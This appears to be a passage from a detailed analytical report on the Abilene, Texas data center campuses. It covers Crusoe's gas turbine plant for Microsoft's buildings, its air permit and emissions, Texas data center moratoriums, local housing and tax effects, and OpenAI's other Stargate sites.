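| 700 MW | The IT power of Microsoft's two buildings, rounded up (2 × 336 = 672 MW) |
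| 800 MW | The growth in total site power under Oracle's plan (2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8 GW) |
| 900 MW | The generating capacity Crusoe announced for the new plant |
| 2.1 GW | Crusoe's total for all of Abilene (1.2 + 0.9 GW) |

Microsoft's campus is therefore only about 9 percent bigger than Oracle's plan in IT power. Comparing 600 MW with 900 MW overstates the difference as 50 percent.

The 2.1 GW total is the power the first campus can draw plus the power a new plant can produce. Adding the two makes sense only if Microsoft's campus can use about 900 MW, which seems likely. Its 672 MW of computers would need about 980 MW at the first campus's ratio of IT power to total power, so a 900 MW campus would have to be slightly more efficient. The computers on both campuses will receive only about 1.5 GW of the 2.1 GW that O'Brien described as "computing capacity".

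### Forty-one jet engines

Crusoe applied to the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) for the air permit. The new equipment would generate power "for onsite consumption in data center buildings", according to TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* for permit 182126. The summary uses the regulatory name for the whole Abilene site, Longhorn Data Center, and does not mention Microsoft. However, Epoch AI cites the application as a source on Microsoft's two buildings, so the equipment is almost certainly for the plant Crusoe announced.

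The application is for 1,398 MW of gas turbines, about one and a half times the announced 900 MW, according to *Longhorn Data Center power station*, a page from Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit that tracks energy projects. The page lists two turbine models, GE Vernova's LM2500 and the Aero DT35, along with 190.9 MW of diesel backup. The news organization Floodlight counted 41 turbines and 18 generators in its July 2026 investigation, *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build*. That count is consistent with the capacity in the application, since 41 turbines at 34.1 MW each, the output of the LM2500s at the first campus, would total 1,398 MW.

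The LM2500 is an aeroderivative turbine, a jet engine adapted to turn a generator. These turbines are small for a power station, and a developer can install them in batches and switch on the first ones before the last arrive.

The plant may have shrunk slightly during TCEQ's review. Deceleration, a Texas environmental news site, reports in *Abilene Longhorn Data Center Public Hearing Called for Dec. 21* (2026) that the draft permit would allow 1,330 MW. That is the output of 39 turbines of the same size, so Crusoe may have dropped two.

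Crusoe seems to have planned the plant before Microsoft was involved. According to Floodlight's chronology, Crusoe filed the permit application in 2025, while it was still negotiating with Oracle and OpenAI. Oracle's six buildings would have drawn about 900 MW, which matches the capacity Crusoe later announced for Microsoft. If the plant was originally for Oracle, the year-long wait for power that reportedly deterred OpenAI may have been the time Crusoe needed to get the permit and build the turbines.

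### What a private power plant has to do for itself

A data center on the public grid draws on hundreds of power stations, and if one fails, others make up the difference within seconds. A behind-the-meter plant burns gas delivered by pipeline and sends electricity a short distance by cable to the data center's buildings. Without a grid connection, the operator has to provide all the reserve power.

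Some of the reserves have to act almost instantly. Chips training a model together all pause at the same moments to exchange results, so their demand for power can jump or drop in a fraction of a second. Batteries can follow these changes, which are too fast for turbines, and can also carry the load for a short time while another turbine starts. Crusoe wrote that its batteries would improve reliability, but it did not give their size.

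The operator also needs spare turbines. Supplying 900 MW takes 27 of the 34.1 MW machines at full output, which leaves 12 to 14 spare, depending on whether the count comes from the draft permit or the application. Some turbines will be down for maintenance at any time, others must be ready in case one fails, and all lose output in hot weather, when the cooling systems need the most power. This probably explains why Crusoe asked for so much more than 900 MW.

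Abilene's margin is still large compared with that of a gas plant planned in West Texas. The energy companies Joulent and Chevron are developing the 2.67 GW plant, called Kilby, next to a Microsoft data center, according to the energy news service Argus. It seems likely that Kilby is for Microsoft's campus of about 2 GW at Pecos, which would give it about a third more capacity than the campus needs. The 1,330 MW in the Abilene draft is 48 percent more than 900 MW. Part of the difference between the two margins may come from how each developer rates its turbines.

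### How much gas and how much carbon dioxide

The second cost is fuel. A simple-cycle turbine releases its hot exhaust into the air, while a combined-cycle plant uses the exhaust to make steam for a second turbine. The combined-cycle plant gets more electricity from the same gas but usually takes longer to build. Simple-cycle turbines also need less water, as BriefGlance's *Texas Greenlights Record 7.65 GW Plant to Power America's AI Boom* notes about another West Texas project.

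The figures in the draft permit suggest that the Abilene turbines are simple-cycle. Deceleration reports that the expansion could add nearly 6.8 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. (American permits use short tons of 2,000 pounds.) Running 1,330 MW of turbines at full output all year would produce 11.65 million megawatt-hours (MWh), so emissions would be 0.58 tons, or about 1,170 pounds, per MWh.

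Natural gas releases about 117 pounds of carbon dioxide per million British thermal units (Btu). The turbines would therefore burn about 10 million Btu of gas per MWh and convert about 34 percent of the heat into electricity, which is typical of simple-cycle machines. A modern combined-cycle plant converts 55 percent or more and would emit nearly 40 percent less for the same output.

The plant will not run every turbine at full power all year, because many are spares. The table applies the rate of 0.58 tons per MWh to three average loads.

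| Average load | Electricity per year | Greenhouse gases per year |
|---|---|---|
| 720 MW (80 percent of 900 MW) | 6.3 million MWh | 3.7 million tons |
| 900 MW | 7.9 million MWh | 4.6 million tons |
| 1,330 MW (every turbine at full output) | 11.65 million MWh | 6.8 million tons |

Emissions would most likely be 3.7 to 4.6 million tons, nearly all carbon dioxide. They could be somewhat higher for a given load, because turbines burn more gas per MWh below full power, and operators that want reserve capacity often run them that way.

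Grid electricity in Texas is cleaner on average, because wind, solar and nuclear plants supply part of it. A grid connection might not have cut emissions by the full difference, because existing gas plants may run more to serve a large new user, at least until someone builds other sources. But many of those plants are combined-cycle, so grid power would probably still have been cleaner.

### The first campus: mostly grid, with gas as backup

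The first campus, which relies mainly on the grid, has a much smaller on-site plant. Its ten turbines, five LM2500s and five Solar Turbines Titan 350s, have a combined capacity of 360 MW. Crusoe built the plant in 13 months, from December 2024 to January 2026, according to *Stargate Abilene*, a profile by the energy data company Cleanview, which examined satellite images.

Crusoe told Floodlight that these turbines were only for backup, but the permits allow continuous use and 1.6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, about what the plant would emit if it ran nonstop. O'Brien recounts that when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited in 2025, he told reporters, "We're burning gas to run this data center." Floodlight's thermal camera recorded one turbine running in late March 2026, which could have been normal use or a test.

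These accounts are consistent if "backup" describes the turbines' eventual role. Cleanview suggests they may have supplied much of the power at first so OpenAI could begin training before the full grid connection was ready. In this arrangement, which the industry calls bridge power, a developer generates electricity on site until the grid connection is ready and may then keep the generators in reserve. Oil & Gas Watch's *West Texas ranch could host over 3,400 gas-fired engines for power project* (2026) describes a larger example near Midland.

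Microsoft's plant could follow the same path, as the company plans at Pecos, but Crusoe has not announced a grid connection for it. Crusoe called the plant "dedicated", which suggests that the campus will run on its own power, but it also promised to support "grid resilience", which is hard to do without a connection.

### Why Crusoe didn't wait for the Texas grid

The main argument for an on-site plant is that it avoids the wait for a grid connection. Before a large user can connect, ERCOT, the grid operator, must study whether existing power lines and plants can serve it, and the utility may have to build new ones. So many data center developers have applied to connect that the state had to change how it sorts their requests. On June 18, 2026, the Public Utility Commission of Texas approved a process called Batch Zero for the requests already in line, according to the American College of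 Environmental Lawyers (ACOEL).

A private plant avoids that line, but only if the developer can get turbines. Joulent's chief financial officer, Brian Boland, told Argus that ordering them early had been "critical" to winning the Kilby deal. Crusoe also ordered early. Cleanview counts 29 LM2500 turbines, ten ordered in December 2024 and 19 in June 2025. Only five went to the first campus. The other 24 would provide 818 MW, almost all of the 900 MW, but Crusoe has not announced where it will install them.

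Texas has also made the grid less attractive for large users. In 2025 it passed Senate Bill 6, which covers users of 75 MW or more and lets regulators require those that connect after 2025 to install equipment that allows the grid operator to cut their power in an emergency. A draft rule that the commission published in March 2026 would require developers to pay study fees of at least $100,000 and the full cost of the lines and substations built for them. They would also have to post security of $50,000 per megawatt, which they could lose if they did not follow through.

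For a 900 MW campus, the security would be $45 million, less than 1 percent of the two buildings' estimated cost under Epoch AI's model, so it is unlikely to have driven Crusoe off the grid. The draft rule is aimed mainly at speculative developers, who file requests in several places and build in only one. The authority to cut off a user's electricity matters more to a company like Microsoft, because its chips would earn nothing while idle but still cost the same.

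These rules don't apply to a campus with no grid connection. ACOEL argues that the law turned a way of avoiding the line into a "full secession strategy", though it doubts that the law started the trend. Crusoe ordered its first ten turbines about half a year before the law passed, which supports that doubt. If Crusoe later adds a grid connection for Microsoft, the campus will have to meet the law's conditions for connecting.

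Keeping 900 MW of new demand off the grid also helps other Texans, who would otherwise compete with Microsoft for electricity and might pay for some of the new lines. This is the companies' best argument apart from speed. The benefit lasts only as long as the campus stays off the grid, and other Texans would still compete with it for gas.

At 900 MW, the plant would burn roughly 0.2 billion cubic feet of gas a day, less than 1 percent of what Texas produces. The bigger concern is that the gas supply could be interrupted. In the winter storm of February 2021, wells and processing equipment froze, and gas plants across Texas ran short of fuel when people needed them most. The diesel generators planned for Microsoft's campus could replace only about a fifth of the 900 MW.

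The owner of the first campus's plant asked TCEQ to let the five LM2500s there burn diesel for up to 200 hours a year each in case gas runs short, according to TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* for permit 182267. Global Energy Monitor lists only gas as fuel for the new turbines.

### Local air

Omaira Garcia, an Air Force veteran with two children, lives about 500 yards from the existing turbines and can see their exhaust stacks from the kitchen. Garcia learned about the 41 new turbines from Floodlight's reporters. After learning what was being built next door, the family tried to sell the house but received no offers.

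Crusoe's original application proposed these emissions:

| Pollutant | Tons per year |
|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | 870 |
| Volatile organic compounds | 816 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 760 |
| Particles up to 10 micrometers | 451 |
| of which up to 2.5 micrometers | 313 |
| Sulfur dioxide | 234 |
| Hazardous air pollutants | 50 |

Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and help form smog. Based on Floodlight's figures, the newest coal-fired plant in Texas emits at most about 830 tons a year, so the turbines could come close to that. Crusoe plans to treat the exhaust with selective catalytic reduction, which uses ammonia and a catalyst to turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. A second catalyst would break down carbon monoxide and organic compounds. Neither treatment removes much of the fine particle pollution, which can pass deep into the lungs.

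TCEQ warned that the emissions figures could change during its review, and they may have fallen substantially. Deceleration puts the draft permit's total for common pollutants at just over 1,600 tons. The original figures add up to about 3,100 tons, or 2,300 without organic compounds, which some counts leave out. All these figures are upper limits, and a plant with so many spare turbines should emit much less.

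The new plant is going through a much stricter review than the first one did. Crusoe and its partners got the first ten turbines and 62 diesel generators approved under minor permits, which in Texas require no public notice, comment period or environmental study. TCEQ's *Federal Operating Permit*, a draft for the first campus, confirms that its generating units are covered by a standard permit for West Texas. Crusoe needs a major permit for the 41 new turbines, which requires public comment, environmental reviews and the most effective pollution controls available.

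Critics argue that the whole site should have had a major permit from the start. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the Environmental Protection Agency, told Floodlight that the two-step approach could violate federal policy meant to stop developers from splitting a large project into small ones. James Doty, who monitored air quality at TCEQ for nearly 30 years, doubted that the expansion was a last-minute decision.

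Crusoe's turbine orders give Doty some support. In December 2024, as work on the first plant was starting, Crusoe ordered twice as many LM2500s as it installed there. But it may have wanted the rest for a different site, and in 2024 there was no public plan to expand Abilene beyond 1.2 GW. TCEQ did not answer Floodlight's specific questions but said it issues only permits that comply with state and federal rules, including those on public participation.

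Kathryn Guerra, a former TCEQ employee now at the watchdog group Public Citizen, also questioned whether the agency could enforce the permits it issued. She said TCEQ had resolved 39 of more than 1,400 pending enforcement cases in the past year. TCEQ answered that it had carried out more than 100,000 investigations in 2025 and that its low number of enforcement actions reflected high compliance.

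Similar plants are going up across the state. Floodlight found that nine gas plants tied to Texas data centers could emit more than 130 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, and *Data Center Developers in Texas Plan Massive New Gas Power Projects* (Baddour, 2026) gave a total of over 100 million tons for "a handful" of the largest. The limit in the Abilene draft equals about 5 percent of Floodlight's total. Developers may never build some of these plants. *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* (Thomas, 2026) reports that by November the state had permitted 24 GW of on-site gas power for data centers, but only about 3 GW was running or under construction.

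### A draft permit and a change of governor

Crusoe still had no final permit in early December 2026. A Texas air permit begins with an application and an administrative check. A first public notice then opens the comment period. For larger projects, TCEQ does a technical review and publishes a preliminary decision with a deadline for comments (Rose and Guerra, 2026, *Find Track and Challenge TCEQ Permits for Data Centers*). The Abilene application has reached the draft stage, and on November 20 TCEQ announced a public meeting on it, to be held in Abilene on December 21.

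State politics has made the timing more important. In September, Governor Greg Abbott ordered TCEQ to pause permits for data center projects. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a longer pause until the state has stricter rules. *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers* (Foxhall, 2026) reported that TCEQ began approving permits again in mid-November, while Abbott was still in office. In *Lame-Duck Data Center Rush* (2026), Public Citizen objected that the agency had resumed approvals without telling the public.

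Hinojosa takes office on January 19, 29 days after the meeting in Abilene. To issue the permit before then, TCEQ would have to consider the comments within those 29 days. Opponents can also request a contested case hearing, which is similar to a trial and could delay a decision past January 19. Thomas expects TCEQ to approve another 6 to 10 GW of on-site gas power before Hinojosa takes office. In July, before the pause and the election, Guerra called approval at Abilene "a foregone conclusion".

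Even a permit in January would leave Crusoe little time. Developers in Texas must have a permit before they build a new source of emissions, though they can prepare the land first. Crusoe has promised power by mid-2027 for the first building, which would need about half the plant, or 450 MW. Crusoe would therefore have about six months to install those turbines. The 360 MW plant next door took 13 months, including the land clearing. If Hinojosa stops the permit, Crusoe will need another source of power for Microsoft's buildings, and it has not announced one.

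## The site, Crusoe and the city of Abilene, April to December 2026

While TCEQ was reviewing the permit for Microsoft's power plant, Crusoe was finishing the first campus next door. The target for the last six buildings had already slipped from mid-2026 to the end of the year. Computers were probably running in only two of the six by mid-year, and all six were probably in use by late November.

### The first campus, building by building

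Epoch AI gives these dates for the last six buildings:

| Buildings | In operation by | Total IT power of the campus | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | May 23, 2026 | 412 MW | Estimate from a March satellite image and an April post by Oracle |
| 5 and 6 | September 10, 2026 | 618 MW | Oracle's statement to investors |
| 7 and 8 | November 1, 2026 | 824 MW | Estimate from the pace of Building 3 |

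The September date has the strongest support. On an earnings call that day, Clay Magouyrk told investors that six of the eight buildings "have now been delivered to the customer". Epoch AI takes this to mean that the chips were in place and ready to use. This reading is reasonable because Oracle owns the chips but not the buildings, so it delivers working computers to OpenAI. Workers still seemed to be fitting out Buildings 5 and 6 in late July, so those two could have opened at any time in the six weeks before the call.

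The other two dates are less certain. Buildings 3 and 4 looked finished from above on March 24, but on April 22 Oracle was still giving 200 MW as the capacity in operation, which is only two buildings. Epoch AI added a month, and its timeline now has Building 3 opening on May 23. It based its date for the last two buildings on a comparison. Building 8 looked in March roughly as Building 3 had in September, seven months before Building 3 opened. That count assumes Building 3 opened in April. If it opened on May 23, the same method gives a date of about November 18 for Building 8. Oracle has given no date for either of the last two buildings, and Epoch AI's newest image of the campus is from July 27.

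Satellite images show roofs, cooling equipment, substations and parked cars, but they can't show whether the chips are switched on. The 824 MW total comes from the design of the buildings, and nobody has published a measurement of the electricity the computers use.

Crusoe may have come closer to its original deadline than the table suggests, because it had promised power, not working computers, and the substation looked complete in late July. *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (Hunt, McAfee and Walden, 2026) gives 2027 as the completion date for construction at Abilene, but that date may cover Microsoft's buildings as well.

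Crusoe said that OpenAI has already trained its Astra model at the campus, according to Dina (2026), in *Crusoe raises $3.9bn and starts trucking data centres to spare power*. Model training is the campus's main intended use.

### Microsoft's two buildings

There is much less evidence about progress on the expansion site. Epoch AI's newest image of it dates from January 16, more than two months before Microsoft's lease became public, and shows only land clearing. Epoch AI lists the site as under construction but gives no milestone between that image and the planned opening.

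Epoch AI gives opening dates of September 17, 2027, for the first building and November 11 for the second. It bases them on state filings that give a completion date for building out "an office and data hall". These dates fit Crusoe's promise of power in mid-2027. Building 1 at the first campus took about three months to go from the first racks to full operation, so if Microsoft's first building gets power in June 2027, it could open in September.

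The dates in such filings have been fairly accurate at Abilene. Building 2 looked finished three weeks after its filed date. Building 4 was due by March 24, 2026, but probably opened about two months later. A similar delay would move Microsoft's buildings to November 2027 and January 2028. Crusoe still lacked the air permit in early December, which could cause a longer delay.

Neither Crusoe nor Microsoft has announced a change of tenant, size or schedule since July. However, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered two pauses on data center approvals, which threatened the schedule.

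### What the Texas moratorium covers

In his first order, on August 3, Abbott told the Public Utility Commission and ERCOT, the grid operator, to audit every data center seeking to connect to the public grid before letting any project move forward, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). ERCOT was considering requests for more than 474 GW, over five times the record demand on its grid, and about 90 percent of the new requests were for data centers. Developers had to disclose their tax breaks, owners, water and electricity use, any power plants of their own, and what they were doing to protect neighbors.

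The order set no completion date for the audit and did not make clear whether a project could proceed after passing its own audit or had to wait for all the others, according to *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day. ERCOT postponed Batch Zero, its review of the large projects already in line. It later aimed to finish the audit by December, according to Walton (2026), in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*. About 300 large data centers faced possible delays, but many others fell outside the order, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026).

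The August order did not apply to the first campus. The law firm Linklaters wrote that the order did not affect data centers already in operation. Industrial Info Resources, a company that tracks construction, presumed in *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion* that the moratorium would have little effect on projects already under way. The order also seems not to apply to Microsoft's campus, because the campus will have its own power plant and Crusoe has not announced any request for a grid connection.

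The second order did apply to Microsoft's campus, because the private plant that kept the campus out of ERCOT's queue needed an environmental permit. On September 21, Abbott wrote that "TCEQ will issue no permits sought by data center projects" until the audits were complete (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). Crusoe's application for 41 gas turbines was pending at the time.

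That pause lasted eight weeks, until TCEQ resumed approvals on November 16, according to Public Citizen. It was only partial, since Public Citizen and FracTracker, a group that maps energy projects, counted 35 permitting actions in the weeks after Abbott's order (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds*).

Crusoe may have lost less than eight weeks, because TCEQ's staff may have kept working on its application during the pause. HPPR's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) describes a pause in approvals, while Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) says regulators "resumed reviewing" permits, which implies that reviews had stopped too. TCEQ announced the public meeting on the Abilene permit only four days after approvals resumed, which seems too soon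 if all work had stopped in September.

### Crusoe's other customers

Crusoe suffered little visible harm from losing Oracle as the expansion's tenant. It had a replacement with much better credit within three weeks. Its June deals with Meta cover about 1.6 GW, nearly twice the capacity of the expansion site. A Bloomberg report cited by Stan places those projects in Childress, Texas, and Warrenton, Missouri. Crusoe is also developing a campus for Google in Armstrong County, near Amarillo.

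Crusoe had more trouble with a site in southeast Wyoming, where it had been planning a campus with the energy company Tallgrass, using fuel cells, gas turbines and grid power. It paused the project in June after failing to win customers, including Google, according to *Crusoe claimed it “paused” a plan to build a Wyoming data center* (Collins, 2026), which also reported that Google had pressed Crusoe to stop. On November 6, Crusoe announced that Google had bought the site. It gave no price and presented the sale as the planned end of its "pre-development work".

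In Wyoming, Crusoe had approvals and a power plan but no tenant, and it sold the site before construction. At Abilene in March, Meta and Microsoft were both in talks for land that Crusoe had only begun to clear. The difference may be because Crusoe had already put up buildings next door to the Abilene site and ordered turbines early, and because Nvidia was helping to find a customer. But the Wyoming case shows that finding a replacement tenant quickly was far from certain, even in a year when large cloud companies were short of capacity.

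By November, Crusoe had more than 6 GW under contract and over 40 GW in its pipeline of projects it hopes to build. If the 6 GW is total site power, the usual measure in Crusoe's announcements, the two Abilene campuses make up about a third of it, and Microsoft's alone about 15 percent. Without Microsoft, Crusoe would have had noticeably less power under contract, but the difference would have been smaller than the Meta deals.

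On September 17 Crusoe announced that it had raised $3.9 billion at a valuation of $30.9 billion, Dina reported. In July it had been in talks to raise $3 billion. Nvidia, which had paid the deposit on the expansion site, was one of the investors. Crusoe put the total value of its contracts at more than $140 billion, which customers have agreed to pay over many years. Crusoe still has to build much of what they are paying for. In October it announced a $700 million financing facility with Neuberger Specialty Finance for power equipment, but the announcement's title does not tie the money to a particular site.

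Crusoe will spend part of the new money on data centers much smaller than Abilene. It makes modular units, called Spark, in its own factories and trucks them to places with spare electricity. It plans to produce up to 1 GW of them a year at a plant outside Denver. Chase Lochmiller, Crusoe's chief executive, told the Wall Street Journal that "you don't actually need an Abilene" to serve finished models to users. If customers agree, demand for very large campuses will depend more on training.

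### Taxes and permanent jobs in Abilene

The city of Abilene gave Stargate an 85 percent tax abatement, so the owners pay only 15 percent of the normal tax on the property it covers. Taylor County approved a 20-year abatement. Hunt and colleagues reported that Oracle estimates Abilene will receive about $30 million a year, including money from the influx of workers as well as from the site itself. If all $30 million came from the abated property tax, the full bill would be $200 million a year and the city would be giving up $170 million of it. The city is probably giving up less than that, because some of the $30 million comes from other sources.

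The city might not have attracted the project without the abatement, so the $170 million isn't simply a loss. Texas counties have little power to regulate construction, and Phil Crowley, the Taylor County judge (the county's chief elected official), said at a public meeting in September that an abatement is their only way to get any authority over a data center. Protesters at the meeting wanted more openness about such agreements, according to KTTZ's *Panel tackles persistent concerns around Abilene's AI boom* (2026). One carried a sign reading "No More Backroom Data Center Deals".

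Local officials emphasize what the new revenue could pay for. In Oracle's company interview *‘Mid-Sized and Mighty’* (2026), Misty Mayo, who heads the Development Corporation of Abilene, listed roads, school buildings and fuller hotels. She also described a taxi operator who had rented six more cars to keep up with demand. When reporters visited downtown in August, a brewery employee had noticed many customers from the data center, but staff at a theater, a coffee shop and a delicatessen had seen no increase. Most of the business Mayo described comes from construction workers and will shrink when they leave.

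Forecasts of permanent jobs range from about 100 to nearly 1,700. The high figure comes from Oracle's 2025 fact sheet and included the "nearby expansion" that Oracle later dropped. By August 2026 Oracle was forecasting 1,000 long-term jobs, and the dropped expansion may account for much of the difference. The low figure comes from ConstructConnect, a construction data company cited by The Texas Tribune. ConstructConnect also put the construction workforce at 1,500, but Oracle has had up to 9,000 people on the site, so ConstructConnect was probably describing an early phase. If 100 people can run the first two buildings, eight buildings would need about 400. A large data center needs to create only 20 jobs to qualify for Texas's sales tax exemption.

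### Construction safety

In June Oracle responded to a news report alleging many accidents and poor conditions at the site. Souders (2026) wrote for the company in *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene* that there had been no work-related deaths in nearly 20 million hours of work, and that the rate of recorded incidents was about 2.5 times lower than the industry benchmark. Souders added that Oracle and its partners had investigated and "did not substantiate the central claims", that workers had air-conditioned places to rest, and that only licensed people did electrical work requiring a license.

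Twenty million hours is about 10,000 years of full-time work. American construction has roughly one death per 10,000 full-time workers a year, so an average project of this size would have had about one. Having no deaths is good, but it could easily be luck. The incident rate would be stronger evidence if Oracle had published the underlying numbers. Employers compile injury records themselves, and any unrecorded injuries would make the site look safer than it was. Oracle's investigation has the same weakness, since the companies that ran the site took part in it. Oracle mentioned regular outside audits and more than 14,000 safety inspections by its partners, but published none of the results.

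### The housing shortage

Abilene was short of housing before the data center came. It lacked more than 5,000 homes in April 2023, and about 6,000 workers had since moved there to build Stargate, according to KACU's *Community organizers want more done to address Abilene housing shortage* (2026). By August 2026 the average rent was almost $2,600 a month, Hunt and colleagues reported, citing the property site Zillow. That was more than $800, or nearly 50 percent, higher than a year earlier, and above Austin's average, the state capital. KTTZ reported that rents had doubled or even tripled, but this probably describes individual leases, not the average.

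The poorest tenants have had the most trouble finding housing. Michael Prado, who works at the Abilene Hope Haven shelter, said some families on federal housing assistance could spend no more than $1,020 a month, including utilities, on a one-bedroom home, and that such homes no longer existed. Finding a permanent home for someone at the shelter used to take just over a month and can now take six months. Families with children and data center workers who lost their jobs have started coming to the shelter. In June, Abilene Christian University said more than 100 incoming students had nowhere to live in the fall, and it planned to reopen a residence hall it had meant to demolish.

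The data center is very likely the main reason for the sudden rise, because rents jumped while thousands of its workers were looking for somewhere to live. Other causes include Abilene's three universities, an Air Force base whose mission is about to grow, and the workers needed for the data center Google is building in Haskell County, north of the city, and for Oracle's campus in Shackelford County. Prado told the reporters it wasn't certain that the data center was to blame.

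Building data centers also slows home construction, because both need electricians. Gene Lantrip, an Abilene homebuilder, told The Texas Tribune that houses now take two months longer to finish. The city has sped up approval of new housing and allowed several new RV parks where workers can live temporarily. Google gave $50,000 to help with homelessness. When a Google representative mentioned the gift at the September meeting, the audience objected loudly that it was far too little.

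People who live beside the site want to sell their homes and can't. Paul Daniel, an 81-year-old neighbor, had planned to leave the family's home of 44 years to the children but expects it to be worth much less. Crusoe told Floodlight, whose investigation The Texas Tribune republished, that its investments were paying for fire trucks, school expansions and road improvements, and that it took quality-of-life concerns seriously.

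If Crusoe had found no new tenant for the expansion site, most of the construction workers could have left Abilene around the end of 2026, and rents might have started to fall. Instead, some workers will probably stay until at least November 2027 to build Microsoft's buildings and power plant. Neither Crusoe nor Microsoft has published how many workers the second campus will need. It may need fewer than the first because it has two buildings instead of eight, but each building is much larger and the power plant is more than twice the size.

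## OpenAI's demand for computing power after Abilene

Microsoft's lease showed that another company wanted the expansion site, but it did not show whether OpenAI still wanted as much computing power as before. Some commentators took OpenAI's refusal as a sign that it had promised to buy more computing power than it could afford and was starting to cut back. Others thought its demand was unchanged and the capacity had moved to another site.

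### Retreat or relocation

Those who thought OpenAI was retreating could also point to its spending plans. Two weeks before Bloomberg's report on the expansion, a source told Reuters that OpenAI planned to spend about $600 billion on computing through 2030, according to The Manila Times' *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030* (2026). Futurism compared this with an earlier commitment of $1.4 trillion and concluded that Sam Altman had noticed the company was overcommitted. The two totals may cover different periods, so the cut may be smaller than it looks. In March, Computing's *Oracle and OpenAI Texas AI datacentre expansion stalls amid financing concerns* treated the end of the expansion as another reason to doubt that technology companies could sustain their spending on AI.

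The Information asked on March 9 whether demand for AI computing was cooling and wrote that "the short answer is no". OpenAI wrote in an April 29 post, *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), that its strategy had not changed.

If OpenAI was cutting back on computing power, it should have canceled more projects during 2026, signed few large contracts and lowered its spending plans again. If it had only moved the planned capacity elsewhere, it should have continued work at its other sites, had room at one of them for the extra 600 MW, and kept signing contracts. A few cancellations would fit either explanation, because a company that considers hundreds of sites will drop some of them.

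"Demand" here can also mean how much computing OpenAI could use, how much it can pay for, or how much it can confidently predict it will need. A company may want more computers than it can afford, or it may have the money but not know how many it will need in two years.

### The other American sites

In September 2025, OpenAI's plans for Stargate came to nearly 7 GW, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI’s infrastructure platform to open five new data centers* (2025). By April 17, 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted more than 9 GW at seven sites. Part of the increase comes from a new campus in Michigan, and part may come from Epoch AI's use of total site power. These are the six sites besides Abilene:

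| Site | Developer | Expected owner of the chips | Planned total site power | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | 2.0 GW | Steel frames for three buildings, roofing on one; no computers running (August 2026) |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | Oracle | 2.2 GW | Under construction (September 2026) |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | 1.3 GW | Foundation work (February 2026) |
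| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle | 1.4 GW | Foundation work (March 2026) |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy, a SoftBank company | SoftBank | 1.2 GW | Steel frame and roofing on the first building (March 2026) |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank | Under 0.3 GW | Some land cleared (February 2026) |

The later statuses come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* and *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*.

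All six sites showed some activity in the spring, so OpenAI's decision not to expand at Abilene did not lead to a series of cancellations in the United States. But progress was slow, and Epoch AI expected five of the sites to be complete at the end of 2028 and gave no date for Lordstown. On November 30, Epoch AI ranked Abilene third in the world by IT power and second by computing capacity. None of the six other sites was among the five largest by power, so none had reached 636 MW.

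Some of the original schedules had also slipped. In September 2025, OpenAI planned for Milam County and Lordstown to reach a combined 1.5 GW within 18 months (about March 2027), according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture*. Lordstown is mainly a factory for AI servers, and the town has banned future data centers. Bisnow also gave 2026 as the delivery date for the New Mexico campus, though that date may have covered only the first building. Workers there were still laying foundations in February.

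These delays mean that OpenAI's plans were far ahead of its working capacity, and that it could still abandon several sites before anyone had spent most of the money. They don't show that OpenAI wanted less computing power. Developers need permits, power equipment and loans however much computing power their customer wants, and waiting hurts OpenAI if it is short of computing power.

### Where the 600 megawatts went

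Neither OpenAI nor Oracle has named the site that took the 600 MW, and neither did the source quoted by Babu and Singh.

Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* lists Oracle sites of 1.4 GW in Shackelford County, up to 1.5 GW in New Mexico and about 1 GW in Wisconsin. These figures seem to be for IT power, because Vantage reports 1.4 GW of IT power at Shackelford County and Epoch AI converts that to 2 GW of total site power. The three sites total about 3.9 GW, and adding the 600 MW at Abilene gives about 4.5 GW, which matches the capacity Oracle had agreed to develop for OpenAI.

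The Michigan site was not among those announced in September 2025. It would have about 1 GW of IT power, more than the Abilene expansion, so judging by size alone, it is the most likely replacement.

However, Oracle was already planning the Michigan campus in December, before OpenAI is thought to have turned down Abilene. For a while, the plans would have totaled about 5.5 GW, a gigawatt more than the agreement required. Dropping the 600 MW expansion would have reduced them to 4.9 GW. In that case, the capacity "moved" only in the sense that Oracle no longer needed Abilene to reach 4.5 GW. OpenAI would have kept its agreement with Oracle but given up an option to go beyond it.

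The construction dates point to Shackelford County instead. OpenAI reportedly wanted Rubin chips before the Abilene expansion could have power, and Vantage promised to hand over its first Shackelford County building in late 2026. The Michigan site still had only foundation work in March. Shackelford County was also one of the campuses that already had loans in place.

The New Mexico campus probably didn't take all 600 MW. Adding that much to its earlier plans would have increased its IT power by about 40 percent. Epoch AI raised its projection for the campus by only 11 percent, from 4.6 million H100-equivalents in April to 5.1 million in September, and a change in Epoch's assumptions could account for that. There are no comparable later projections for the other Oracle sites, and the 600 MW can't be traced to any one of them.

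### Spending plans before and after March

OpenAI has described its plans in gigawatts at some times and in dollars at others:

| Date | Target or plan |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Stargate: $500 billion and 10 GW in the United States |
| September 2025 | A partnership for 10 GW of Nvidia systems |
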